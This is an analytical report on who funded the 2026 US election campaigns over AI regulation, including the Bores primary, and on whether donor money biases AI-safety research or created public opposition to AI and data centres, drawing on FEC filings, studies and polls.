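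Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its main organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Public First Action says it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

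Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes the two gifts as half of the group's $80 million. But the group announced that total three weeks before the second gift, so Anthropic's share was probably a quarter in June and at most about two-fifths after the July gift.

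Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, other donors' money can go to super PACs instead. The restriction does mean that someone other than Anthropic formally paid for the advertisements about candidates, and the public mostly cannot find out who.

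According to filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the three super PACs had taken in about $30 million by the end of September, excluding transfers among themselves. About $24 million of that, or four-fifths, came from Public First Action, so its original source is hidden. The remaining donors are mostly people who work in AI. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic employee, gave nearly as much. Anthropic staff supplied almost two-thirds of that committee's money, but an employee of Google DeepMind, who presumably did not mean to help a competitor, gave $250,000.

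For advertisements about candidates, the committees that want more openness from AI companies disclose less about their own donors than the industry's committees do. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of publicly calling for a federal standard while privately working against any regulation.

Smaller groups also took part. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* describes You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, and DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a small-donor group organised by employees of AI companies, spent more than $1 million against each of two current or aspiring members of Congress.

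| Group | Wants | Money and date | Known donors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter rules | $75.1m raised, August 2025 to November 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz $50m; the Brockmans $25m | Citation Needed |
| Think Big | Lighter rules | $18.5m spent by November 2026 | Mostly Leading the Future | Citation Needed |
| American Mission | Lighter rules | $16.3m spent by November 2026 | Mostly Leading the Future | Citation Needed |
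| Building the Future | Lighter rules | $2.5m spent, October and November 2026 | None listed by late November | Citation Needed |
| Build American AI | Lighter rules | Not public | Not public | Citation Needed |
| Meta's committees | Lighter rules | $1.9m spent by 22 June 2026 (unconfirmed) | Meta | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |
| Public First Action | Stricter rules | Over $80m raised by 30 June 2026 (own figure) | Anthropic: $20m in February, $20m more in July | Axios; Anthropic |
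| Public First super PAC | Stricter rules | About $4.9m raised by 30 September 2026 | Anthropic staff about $3.2m; Public First Action $1m | Transformer |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Stricter rules | $18.5m on candidates by 1 December 2026 | Mostly Public First Action | Transformer |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Stricter rules | $7.9m on candidates by 1 December 2026 | Mostly Public First Action | Transformer |
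| You Can Push Back | Stricter rules | $3.3m on the Bores race by June 2026 | Chris Larsen | Transformer |
| DREAM NYC | Stricter rules | $2.5m on the Bores race by June 2026 | AI workers and others | Transformer |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules | Over $2m on two races in 2026 | Small donors | Daily Caller News Foundation |

The rows do not add up to a grand total, because many of the same dollars appear in several of them.

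Sources differ on which network spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Public First more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. FEC filings show more spending by Leading the Future, with $37.3 million from its committees for or against federal candidates and about $26 million from Public First's two party committees. The differences may come from state races, issue advertisements, running costs and gifts to other groups. For example, Public First sent $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

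Both networks were large for single-issue groups but small compared with the biggest political donors. Fairshake spent $166 million in the same elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Influencers and paid organisers

Advertisements about candidates are the best-documented part of the spending, while campaigns to change public opinion of AI leave far fewer records. Build American AI runs issue campaigns and what it presents as grassroots organising. Common Dreams reports that it has opposed state rules on AI and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override them. Jackson and Totoni found that it also recruited influencers to promote data centres.

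Influencers have been offered about $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The industry's election advertisements use the same theme. One of the first praised a Texas Republican for supporting American technology investment "so we can defeat China". Even if a creator sincerely agrees and what she says is true, a viewer who doesn't know about the payment will think she chose the subject herself. Videos are also cheap compared with television. The $8.2 million that Think Big spent against one candidate would have paid for about 1,600 videos at that price.

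AI-risk organisations also pay creators. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, runs a Digital Media Accelerator that funds people who make videos and other online material about the dangers of AI. It invites applications publicly, but someone watching a funded video learns about the money only if the creator mentions it. As with research grants, the money may go to people who were already worried.

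Critics have also accused two groups of astroturfing: Humans First, which split in 2026, and Irreplaceable, which paid student organisers. Paying organisers does not prove the accusation, because trade unions and political parties also pay organisers to recruit people who then act for their own reasons. It would be astroturfing if Irreplaceable presented paid students as volunteers, or if its events had no real supporters apart from the people it paid. Contracts and job advertisements could settle the first question. Settling the second would require finding out who came to the events and whether they were paid.

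The split in Humans First makes its funding harder to interpret. A grant made before the split doesn't show that the donor supports either side now. Tax returns may eventually show foundation grants to either group, but not gifts from individuals. The same limits apply to Build American AI, whose claim to grassroots support deserves the same scrutiny.

### The Tarbell Center and the charge of bought coverage

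The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives grants to reporters and pays for fellowships that place journalists in newsrooms. Critics of AI-risk organisations say its donors are buying coverage. The Center responds that its editorial independence rules are meant to keep funders out of decisions about stories.

Such rules can stop a donor from ordering or killing an article, but the money can still affect how much coverage there is. A newspaper that cannot afford an AI reporter will publish more about AI if it takes one whose salary the Center pays, even if every article is fair. The Center could also favour applicants who already worry about catastrophe.

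The Center also publishes Transformer, whose reporting is some evidence against the cruder accusation. Transformer criticised the committees on the AI-risk side for hiding their donors, which a publication that took orders from AI-risk donors would have little reason to do. In *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, it revealed that Anthropic's first gift could not pay for election advertisements and warned that candidates on the AI-risk side might be even more outspent than people expected. That article was useful to both sides. A few articles cannot rule out a subtler bias in which subjects Transformer covers or whom it quotes. A better test would compare stories by Tarbell fellows with stories on the same events by their colleagues in the same newsrooms.

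### From donor to result: the Bores primary

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores ran in 2026 for the Democratic nomination in a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill the legislature passed covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue, and the final law covers only those with more than $500 million. Both thresholds exempt the small companies that, according to the capture claim, such rules are supposed to drive out of business.

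Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target and never opposed anyone else. The money originally came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer. It gave $10 million more in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big then bought the advertisements against Bores. Transformer lists individual purchases of $50,000 to $257,000 in March. In total, Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, more than a fifth of the network's spending on federal candidates.

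The first advertisement, which appeared in December 2025, said that Bores would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI, costing jobs and failing to keep people safe. It also said that he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", which Popular Information called inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. The advertisement linked these facts into a chain of payments that neither establishes. The funding charge had become a campaign message, and the advertisement's makers evidently expected Manhattan Democrats to care who else had funded Bores's cause.

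Later advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and taking donations from its employees. Yet Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, supported Leading the Future.

Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as his opponents in the AI industry. Transformer found that Jobs and Democracy PAC supplied more than $13 million of a total above $19 million, while NDTV Profit puts the Public First network's share at $15 million. Employees of AI companies gave another $450,000 directly to his campaign. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the contest as a fight between two wings of the technology industry, one tied to investors in OpenAI and the other to Anthropic.

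Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, and both the congressman and the governor endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million on Lasher's behalf, more than Think Big spent against Bores.

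The odds also don't clearly show whether the attacks helped or hurt Bores. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks made him nationally known and attracted friendly press coverage and money, so they may have helped him. But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, as other candidates faded. Bores might have done better without the attacks or worse without his allies' millions, and one election is not enough to separate the two effects.

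Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other politicians from regulating AI than about this seat. Fairshake had spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, partly to warn others not to cross the cryptocurrency industry. If deterrence was Leading the Future's aim, the campaign against Bores may have backfired. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending. The industry also didn't gain a reliable ally in Lasher, who supported a national moratorium on building data centres and told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

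### How the candidates fared in November

Leading the Future had a higher success rate in the general election than Public First. At least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its help. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

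Both networks concentrated on primaries, where candidates are less well known and a few million dollars goes further. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept calculated from FEC records that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. CNBC had counted 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's first 28 candidates, with one defeat and two contests still to come. This win count has the same weakness as the November results, because the committees chose whom to support after seeing who was likely to win.

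Democrats won heavily in 2026. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler interpret this partly as a rejection of the technology industry. Leading the Future spent almost twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats, while Public First spent about 70 per cent of its candidate money through its Democratic committee. A swing to the Democrats for any reason, such as the economy, would therefore have made Public First's choices look better.

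In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat doesn't show that the advertisements failed, since she might have lost by more without them. About half of the money came from Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October. On 1 December Transformer still listed no donations to it, because the latest report covered only the period to the end of September. A super PAC that starts late enough can avoid disclosing its donors until after the election.

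Public First helped to elect Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state laws on AI. Both had supported regulation before they received its help, so their views are not evidence that campaign spending can buy a politician's opinion. Some candidates backed by Leading the Future provide evidence that it cannot. Ben McAdams of Utah, who received $1.1 million in support, has called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state rules that its donors oppose.

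The spending may still bring results in Congress. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, noted after the election that no AI law can pass the Senate without 60 votes. A group that wants to prevent regulation therefore needs only a minority of senators. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and that would need 60 votes too.

None of these results shows whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind about AI. Leading the Future's advertisement for the Texan candidate never mentioned AI and called him a "Trump Conservative", so it could have won over voters who still disliked data centres. To measure an advertisement's effect, researchers have to choose at random who sees it, then compare the views of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Campaigns often run such tests before they buy airtime, but the FEC doesn't require them to publish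 the results.

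## Studies of the research field: does the money shape the conclusions?

Researchers should report what they find, whoever funds them. According to the bias claim, AI-risk researchers don't, because their donors' money or a shared ideology settled their conclusions in advance. Scholars have studied the field's culture, its papers and the opinions of AI experts outside it. None of these studies directly measured whether grants change researchers' conclusions, so the evidence on the bias claim is indirect.

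### How much a biased report is worth

Funding can make a researcher's claim weaker evidence, though the claim may still be true. The more likely the researcher would have been to say the same thing if it were false, the weaker the evidence.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a kind of AI is dangerous. An independent researcher reports danger 80 per cent of the time when it exists and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If 20 out of 100 such cases were dangerous, she would raise 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones. Half of her alarms would be correct, so a report of danger from her should raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent.

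Suppose a biased researcher reports danger 95 per cent of the time when it exists and 76 per cent of the time when it doesn't. In the same 100 cases, he would raise 19 correct alarms and about 61 false ones, so his report should raise the estimated chance of danger to only about 24 per cent.

The biased researcher's report is very slight evidence of danger. It would be evidence of safety only if he raised the alarm more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones. A critic who argues that AI must be harmless because rich donors pay for the warnings is assuming something like that. The researcher's bias also doesn't affect anyone else's testimony, so a reader who ignores him completely should still put the chance of danger at 50 per cent after hearing from the independent researcher.

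A report is stronger evidence when it goes against the researcher's bias. For example, if a researcher biased towards finding danger says that a system is safe, the estimated chance that it is dangerous should fall from 20 to 5 per cent, because he rarely calls a dangerous system safe. For the same reason, a warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone whose employer would prefer silence.

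Biased reports can also add up if the researchers reached them separately. With these numbers, reports from about six biased researchers provide as much evidence as a report from one independent researcher. But if all six learned the same arguments from the same forum, or a funder chose them because they already agreed, their reports together may provide little more evidence than a single biased report. The weight of agreement among AI-risk researchers therefore depends on how separately they formed their views, as well as on who pays them.

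### A close-knit community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI-safety community recruits people and produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

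The introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads books such as *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of machines smarter than people) and finds the community's forums. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. The same community has now shaped both her career and her reading. She may be right about AI, but if someone who followed the same path agrees with her, that is only weak evidence that they are right.

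The study has no comparison group, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, including AI ethics researchers who work on present harms such as discrimination. Cancer researchers also have mentors, conferences and prizes, so having them doesn't show that AI safety is unusually uniform. The study appeared in a journal issue that criticised the concentration of power in AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* explains. The issue's editors may have welcomed a critical account of the field, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

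Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, compare the field with other social movements. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems that ordinary people could act on. AI-risk organisations started with a technical problem for specialists and raised money from a few rich donors instead of a large membership. Campos and Schiff think this leaves the field vulnerable when a donor fails, as Sam Bankman-Fried did. They also repeat other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and partly blame the influence of the rationalists.

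Their comparison suggests another reason why a donor's bias could last. Conservation donors can count animals or test the water to see whether their money helped, but donors trying to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot observe the catastrophes their money prevented. They must judge projects by indirect signs, and which signs look encouraging depends on what they already believe about AI.

But the chapter also contains evidence of real disagreement. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI, and it turned to the dangers only in 2005. From about 2015 a second group, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, argued that AI would improve more gradually and be easier to make safe than MIRI expected. Open Philanthropy's grants nonetheless helped sustain MIRI. People in the field still argue about whether Open Philanthropy's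 $30 million grant to OpenAI made the world more dangerous, and whether Anthropic does more good than harm.

A grantmaker that funded only people who agreed with it would not have supported MIRI. But both groups think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they disagree mainly about how likely that is and what to do about it. Donors could tolerate fierce arguments like this and still fund few people who think the danger is negligible.

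### What safety researchers publish, and with whom

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to find out what AI-safety research is about. They searched two large indexes of academic literature for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. This gave them almost 2,800 candidates, which they narrowed to 383 by reading.

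The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, the errors an AI system makes when its data are faulty or unusual. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would let people correct it, which is much closer to the fear of losing control. Most of this work would be worth doing even if nobody believed that AI could cause extinction, so the bias claim has little relevance to it.

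The method partly explains the result. A search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noisy data. AI-risk researchers publish much of their work on web forums and in papers that have not yet passed peer review, and the review excluded the forums and most of those papers. The search also ended in November 2023. The review is therefore good evidence that "AI safety" covers much more than the research its critics have in mind, but it offers little evidence about what Coefficient's grantees conclude.

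Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. The two pure groups were almost the same size, and fewer than a tenth of the papers were mixed.

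In the network of authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half would have been. A few people made most of the connections between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the same-camp share rose to 89.7 per cent.

The division may be less sharp than this suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists. The percentages that Roytburg and Miller give for each camp (73.5 for safety and 68.2 for ethics) fit the overall figure exactly if the calculation covers only authors who belong wholly to one camp, which would leave out the people most likely to connect the two. Counting joint papers also misses other contact, because researchers can read and criticise each other without writing together.

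The division may also have causes other than money. Roytburg and Miller trace it to substantive differences. Ethics researchers object that extinction distracts from present harms, and engineers complain that demands for "justice" are hard to turn into changes in how a model works. Whatever the cause, the ethics researchers who are well placed to question the assumptions of safety research seldom take part in that research.

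Safety researchers have closer links with the AI companies. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a paper for a sociology conference, maps collaborations in a hand-picked set of safety publications and finds people with mixed credentials who connect universities to companies. Campos and Schiff warn that such friendships may discourage AI-risk organisations from funding work that industry leaders would find too hostile. That would bias the field towards criticising the companies too little, whereas people who call it alarmist say it exaggerates the risks.

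### Company money in AI ethics

Critics of AI-risk research often come from AI ethics, where researchers have funders of their own. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track researchers in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They classed researchers as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

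Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 AI-ethics faculty and could establish whether 33 of them had taken Big Tech money. Nineteen had, which is 58 per cent of the 33 but 39 per cent of all 49. The common summary that most AI-ethics faculty had taken Big Tech money therefore holds only for those whose funding could be traced.

With past jobs and support during graduate study included, 32 of the 33 (97 per cent) had some financial tie. That share is probably too high, because a single internship on a CV was enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out required information about grants, education and employment. If none of the 16 people with missing information had any tie, the true share would be 65 per cent.

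Among people whose funding was known, ethics researchers were somewhat more likely than computer scientists in general to have taken company money (58 against 52 per cent) or to have any financial tie (97 against 84 per cent). But 58 per cent of AI researchers in these departments (48 of 83) had taken company money too, so the gap in direct funding may come from working on AI rather than on ethics. The sample covers four rich departments and includes no philosophers or lawyers, who write much of the criticism of AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of people who had taken the money with those of people who hadn't. They stress that they are not questioning anyone's integrity and cannot prove that the companies meant to influence research.

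Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the papers whose authors all worked at universities included thanks to a company, but only three papers in total contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Papers from companies addressed the social impact of AI no less than papers from universities did. This is some evidence that company money didn't stop researchers from publishing on the subject, though a paper can mention social impact without criticising anyone.

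Hagendorff and Meding also summarise research from medicine, where the influence of funding is much better documented. Doctors who say that gifts from drug companies don't affect their judgement are measurably biased. An AI-risk researcher who sincerely denies that a grant has influenced her could therefore be wrong, and so could an ethics researcher with an award from Google. Disclosure doesn't always help, because an expert who has declared a conflict may feel freer to exaggerate.

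Anyone who rejects AI-risk research because of its donors should apply the same rule to AI ethics research. Companies already use this argument against their critics when it suits them. Abdalla and Abdalla recall that Google dismissed a watchdog's criticism because the watchdog received money from Oracle, a rival with a reason to hurt Google.

### Experts who do not depend on AI-risk donors

If money created the worry about AI, experts who have never needed AI-risk grants should not share it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI-safety researchers. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

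In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can overstate a risk that still deserves concern.

The groups differed most on whether the risks are overstated. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

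| Statement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

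If funding biased safety researchers, we would expect them to be more worried than other experts, and they are. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose safety research, which could also explain the difference. The safety group also had only about ten members, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The answers from academics and people in industry are more informative. On average, these respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, though they leaned slightly towards calling the risks overstated. Most of them work on something other than AI risk, so donors to AI-risk research cannot have bought this milder concern directly. The respondents may still have picked it up from books and news coverage that the donors helped to fund.

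Field attributes the disagreement to sceptics knowing less about the subject. Only 15 per cent of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that we can always switch a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But cause and effect could run the other way, since someone who thinks AI will remain a harmless tool has little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the idea that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

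Field also gave his respondents one of four short texts at random. Three warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed anyone's views, but only 87 people reached that part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect.

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of this kind, questioning thousands of NeurIPS authors. According to Field, about 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. The field of AI-risk research is far too small to employ most of these authors.

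Sceptics reply, with some justification, that worried people are more likely to answer surveys about AI risk. Field invited 1,090 people and about a tenth responded, so those who said researchers should be concerned were only about 8 per cent of the people he asked. He hoped that separating the answers by profession would reduce the problem, but this can't correct for which academics chose to reply. The ERA Fellowship funded him and also supplied most of his safety researchers. To his credit, he reported the 43 per cent who think the risks are overstated.

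Interviews can select even more strongly for people who already share a view. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers for their own views and told them not to defer to others, which was a sensible way to get independent answers. But all the interviewees already at least half accepted that AI threatens human survival, so their agreement on that point is no evidence that it does.

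The objection that survey respondents are self-selected is harder to apply to famous scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023, mainly, he said, because of his concerns about the technology. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither needed an AI-risk grant to build his career, and their warnings make it difficult to argue that donors invented the worry. But the number of eminent scientists who are worried doesn't settle how large the danger is. Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta, put the probability of catastrophe below 1 per cent, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99 per cent.

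Staff at AI companies also share the worry, even though their salaries come from selling AI. An employee who resigns to give a warning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, gives up income. Sceptics reply that staff who stay have a financial interest in giving warnings. If alarming talk attracts investors, as supporters of the capture claim argue, it also raises the value of employees' shares.

Many company researchers are not independent of the AI-risk community. Ahmed and colleagues point out that its members have spread throughout the technology industry, so an employee who warns about AI may have held that view before the company hired her. Field's survey offers the sceptics little support, because industry staff were the group most inclined to call the risks overstated. But it included only about 18 of them and did not single out employees of the leading AI companies.

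### Where bias could still enter

The concern among outside experts is strong evidence against the claim that researchers worry about AI only because someone pays them to. Donors could still influence the field through the questions they fund and the people they train.

The tobacco industry is the clearest example of how a funder can bias a field without falsifying any results. Abdalla and Abdalla report that its research council boasted in 1986 of spending more than $130 million and producing nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers, who often controlled the grants, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. A scientist could do honest work with this money and still help the industry draw attention away from cigarettes. The motive became known only when lawsuits exposed internal documents.

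No comparable documents exist about AI-risk donors, and their money pays for warnings about a product instead of reassurance. But a similar effect could arise without bad intent. If donors pay for many experiments designed to provoke an AI system into deceiving people, and for few that measure how often it does so in ordinary use, the published results will look alarming even if every experiment is sound.

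Hiring could have a similar effect. Open Philanthropy paid for courses, fellowships and training for young researchers, many of them outside the universities. One programme, SERI MATS, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Mentors may prefer candidates who share their sense of urgency, and students who think the danger is small may not apply. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

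Outside checking makes a researcher's motives matter less. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for it in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't represent the whole field, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself because other researchers must read it first. It would be fairer to check a few years later whether anyone had repeated the work.

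Researchers could also test directly whether money changes opinions by surveying grant applicants before a decision and again two years later, then comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Another test could use the collapse of FTX in November 2022, when some researchers lost promised grants for reasons unrelated to their views. Their writing from before and after the collapse is still available. If their estimates of the danger fell after they lost the money, that would be evidence for the bias claim.

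These comparisons would miss a funder that had chosen only worried researchers from the start. Detecting this would require the funder to let outsiders send its reviewers pairs of equally good proposals, one in which the applicant expects to find danger and one in which the applicant expects to find safety. If the reviewers regularly preferred the first, the funder would be selecting for worried applicants.

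A third approach would be to compare published papers that donors funded with papers they didn't. Coders who didn't know who funded each paper could judge whether its conclusions went further than its results. Navaie has registered a plan for a larger study in which two people will code each paper, and the same procedure would work here. The sample would need to be bigger than his planned minimum of 30. If half of the donor-funded papers overstated their results and only 30 per cent of the others did, a study would need roughly 90 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

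## Opinion surveys: what the public objects to and why

Opinion polls offer another test of the claim that campaigns manufactured the opposition to AI. If campaigns about catastrophe created the hostility, it should have risen only after they spent their money. It should also be strongest among the people they reached, and those people should cite extinction or loss of control as their reasons. Polls are good at measuring when hostility rose and why people object, but not whom the campaigns reached, because pollsters rarely ask which campaigns a respondent has seen.

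### When the hostility grew

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington. Pew asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew reports that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 52 per cent in June 2026, when 3,488 people answered. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share went from 38 to 52 per cent. It has stayed within two points of that since.

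OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023. Both could have contributed to the jump, and the series doesn't distinguish people who disliked the chatbots from people who had read that AI might end the world. But the super PACs and their allied nonprofits started work in 2025, so they cannot have caused a rise that was over by 2023.

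Adults under 30 are an exception, because their concern kept rising, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Support for government action to prevent job losses from AI grew even more. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, the polling company Ipsos found 43 per cent in favour in April 2023 and 72 per cent in January 2026.

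A polling series by Gallup and Bentley University also shows opinion of AI getting worse. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 39 per cent of Americans now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent. The article dates the 31 per cent figure to 2023 but takes its other comparison from 2025, so it is unclear when the rise happened.

Opposition to data centres grew later and much faster. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects the main polls up to May 2026. In March 2025, Change Research found that 51 per cent of voters supported building data centres locally and 26 per cent opposed it. By April 2026, about 25 per cent supported it and 65 per cent were opposed. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the share of voters comfortable with one in their community fell from 69 per cent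 in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2026.

Wisconsin has the most detailed record, because Marquette University's law school has repeatedly asked voters there whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) reports that 55 per cent said they did in October 2025, 70 per cent in February 2026 and 78 per cent in August. The October question also mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition. This may have pushed some people towards opposition, which would mean the true rise was larger, but nobody tested its effect.

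These dates count against the claim that money from AI-risk donors caused the shift in opinion. Wisconsin's biggest change, 15 points, was complete by the middle of February 2026, the month in which Anthropic first gave money to Public First Action. But the dates don't rule out organised campaigning by other groups. Alberto notes that more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, wrote to Congress in December 2025 to demand a national halt to data-centre construction. These groups have their own paid staff and donors, and they could have influenced voters in Wisconsin.

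### The Annenberg survey

General worry about AI and opposition to data centres can also change independently within a few months. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adult citizens conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Support fell from 21 to 14 per cent, and the share who took neither side shrank by about five points.

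Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country in the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 per cent.

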